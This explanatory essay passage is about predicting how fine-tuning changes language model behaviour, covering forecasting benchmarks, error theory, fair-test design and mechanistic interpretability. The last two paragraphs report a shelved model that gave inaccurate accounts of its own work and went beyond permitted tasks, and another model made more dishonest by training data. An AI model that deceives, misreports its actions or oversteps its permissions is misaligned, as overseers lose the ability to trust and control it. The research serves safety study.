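A simpler method would be to have a language model read the training data and predict what fine-tuning on it will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 5,000 questions. Each question specifies a model, a data set and a type of failure, such as deception, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning will clearly increase that failure. The researchers reserved the five most capable of their 17 models and some of the data sets for the final test.

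The reported score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models that only read examples from the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance. Binder and colleagues found that a model can have some knowledge of how it behaves now. That knowledge apparently doesn't extend to how it would behave after further training.

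Chen and colleagues did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.80, with a simple formula that combines four measurements into the probability of a given failure. They fitted the formula to results from weaker models. The first two measurements are how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it. A language model reads the data to provide the other two, which are how consistently the examples push towards this particular failure and how strongly they push towards any failure. The formula relied mostly on the last of these, which fits the explanation that emergent misalignment happens when a model adopts a generally bad character.

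The failure appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases. The best forecaster had a Brier score of 0.134. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always forecasting 22 per cent would score about 0.17, so the improvement was modest. Many of the data sets also contained deliberate examples of bad behaviour, so the forecaster mainly had to judge how far that behaviour would spread. The researchers measured the outcomes with multiple-choice questions. When they used the method to filter real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

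Some methods, such as influence functions, estimate the effect of individual training examples. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) also mentions datamodels, which predict how training on part of a data set will affect the results on a fixed set of test examples. To use either method, researchers must first choose which behaviour to examine, and they can't choose one they don't expect.

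### How early can a forecast be accurate?

Some of the uncertainty comes from training itself. In the experiments with presidents' numbers, runs that differed only in random seed learned different rules. Someone who sees only the data and the training settings can at best give a probability for each rule.

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, studied how much a forecaster can learn by watching the start of a fine-tuning run. Let R be the model's final score on some task, and I_c the information available after an amount of computation c. The expected squared error of the best possible forecast is

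error(c) = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + V(c)

Here E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the entire run, and V(c) is the extra uncertainty from having seen only part of it. Under certain assumptions about how smoothly training proceeds, the paper proves that V(c) eventually shrinks no faster than a power law, K/c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the training method.

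Suppose the first term is 4, V(c) is 16/√c, and the final score is a percentage. The typical error is the square root of the total, so it is about 4.5 points at c = 1, 2.8 at c = 16 and 2.2 at c = 256. Each further improvement takes much more computation, and the error never falls below 2 points.

Luo and colleagues repeated fine-tuning runs 1,500 times at each stage of training they examined, and found that predictability depended on the task. For judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, knowing the data and model was nearly enough to predict the result without observing any training. For school maths problems, uncertainty about the result fell slowly, so a forecaster had to observe much more of the run. For tasks with very noisy labels, observing more of the run hardly improved the prediction.

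The theorem's proof applies only once training has settled into a regular pattern. It also assumes that the forecaster already knows which score to predict. A surprising behaviour may have no such score until somebody notices it and designs a test for it.

### Explanations after the fact and a fair test

Explaining a surprising result is easier than predicting it. For example, the Bayesian account of the old bird names fits any outcome unless someone specifies beforehand the model's prior probability for each rule.

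A successful forecast is better evidence for a theory than an explanation made after the result, because the forecast could have failed. Suppose one theory gives a behaviour a probability of 90 per cent before training, and a rival gives it 30 per cent. The odds shift towards the first theory by a factor of three if the behaviour appears, and towards the rival by a factor of seven if it doesn't. Varma and colleagues made this kind of forecast when they predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned, which nobody had yet reported.

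A fair test would therefore require forecasters to register their predictions before anyone trains the model. They should give probabilities for specific behaviours, and the organisers should decide in advance how to measure each one. The test should include ordinary data sets that cause no unexpected behaviour, because otherwise a forecaster who always predicts something strange would score well. It should also use models and kinds of data that the forecasters haven't practised on.

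Prediction methods should be tested on cases where informed people disagree. Everyone would predict that a model trained on insecure code will write more of it, so a correct prediction there is little evidence that a method works. Harder cases exist. Ye and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers 64 data sets with known side effects and asked them to predict a behaviour that each causes. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model.

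That result looks much better than the near-chance forecasts from leading models in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the task was probably easier. Each of the 64 data sets had a side effect, and the task was to recognise the more likely of several effects. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given failure would appear at all, and usually it didn't. In both studies, the researchers already had the results when they scored the forecasts, so neither was a full version of the fair test.

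### What a known mechanism adds

Researchers can predict a network's behaviour much better when they know its mechanism, as they do for the modular addition network. With the formula for its scores, they can work out its answer to any sum, including those left out of training, without running the network. They can also tell which wrong answers will score closest to the right one, and that the rule won't work for a larger modulus.

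These predictions come from the finished weights. The training data alone wouldn't be enough, because the network's frequencies also depend on its random starting weights. A developer who understood a model's mechanisms could therefore predict its behaviour before releasing it, but might still be unable to predict the result of training beforehand.

No comparable account exists for a whole language model. Researchers have traced parts of the process behind particular answers, but not enough to predict how a model will respond to any given prompt. Developers therefore still learn much of what they know about a new model by testing it.

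In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. It had also become better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI still had to investigate what had caused the change. It may have considered such problems possible, but its release plan suggests that it didn't expect them to be this serious.

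Tests can also miss problems. Ye and colleagues report that training on a data set of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after the model's release. Anthropic then used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.
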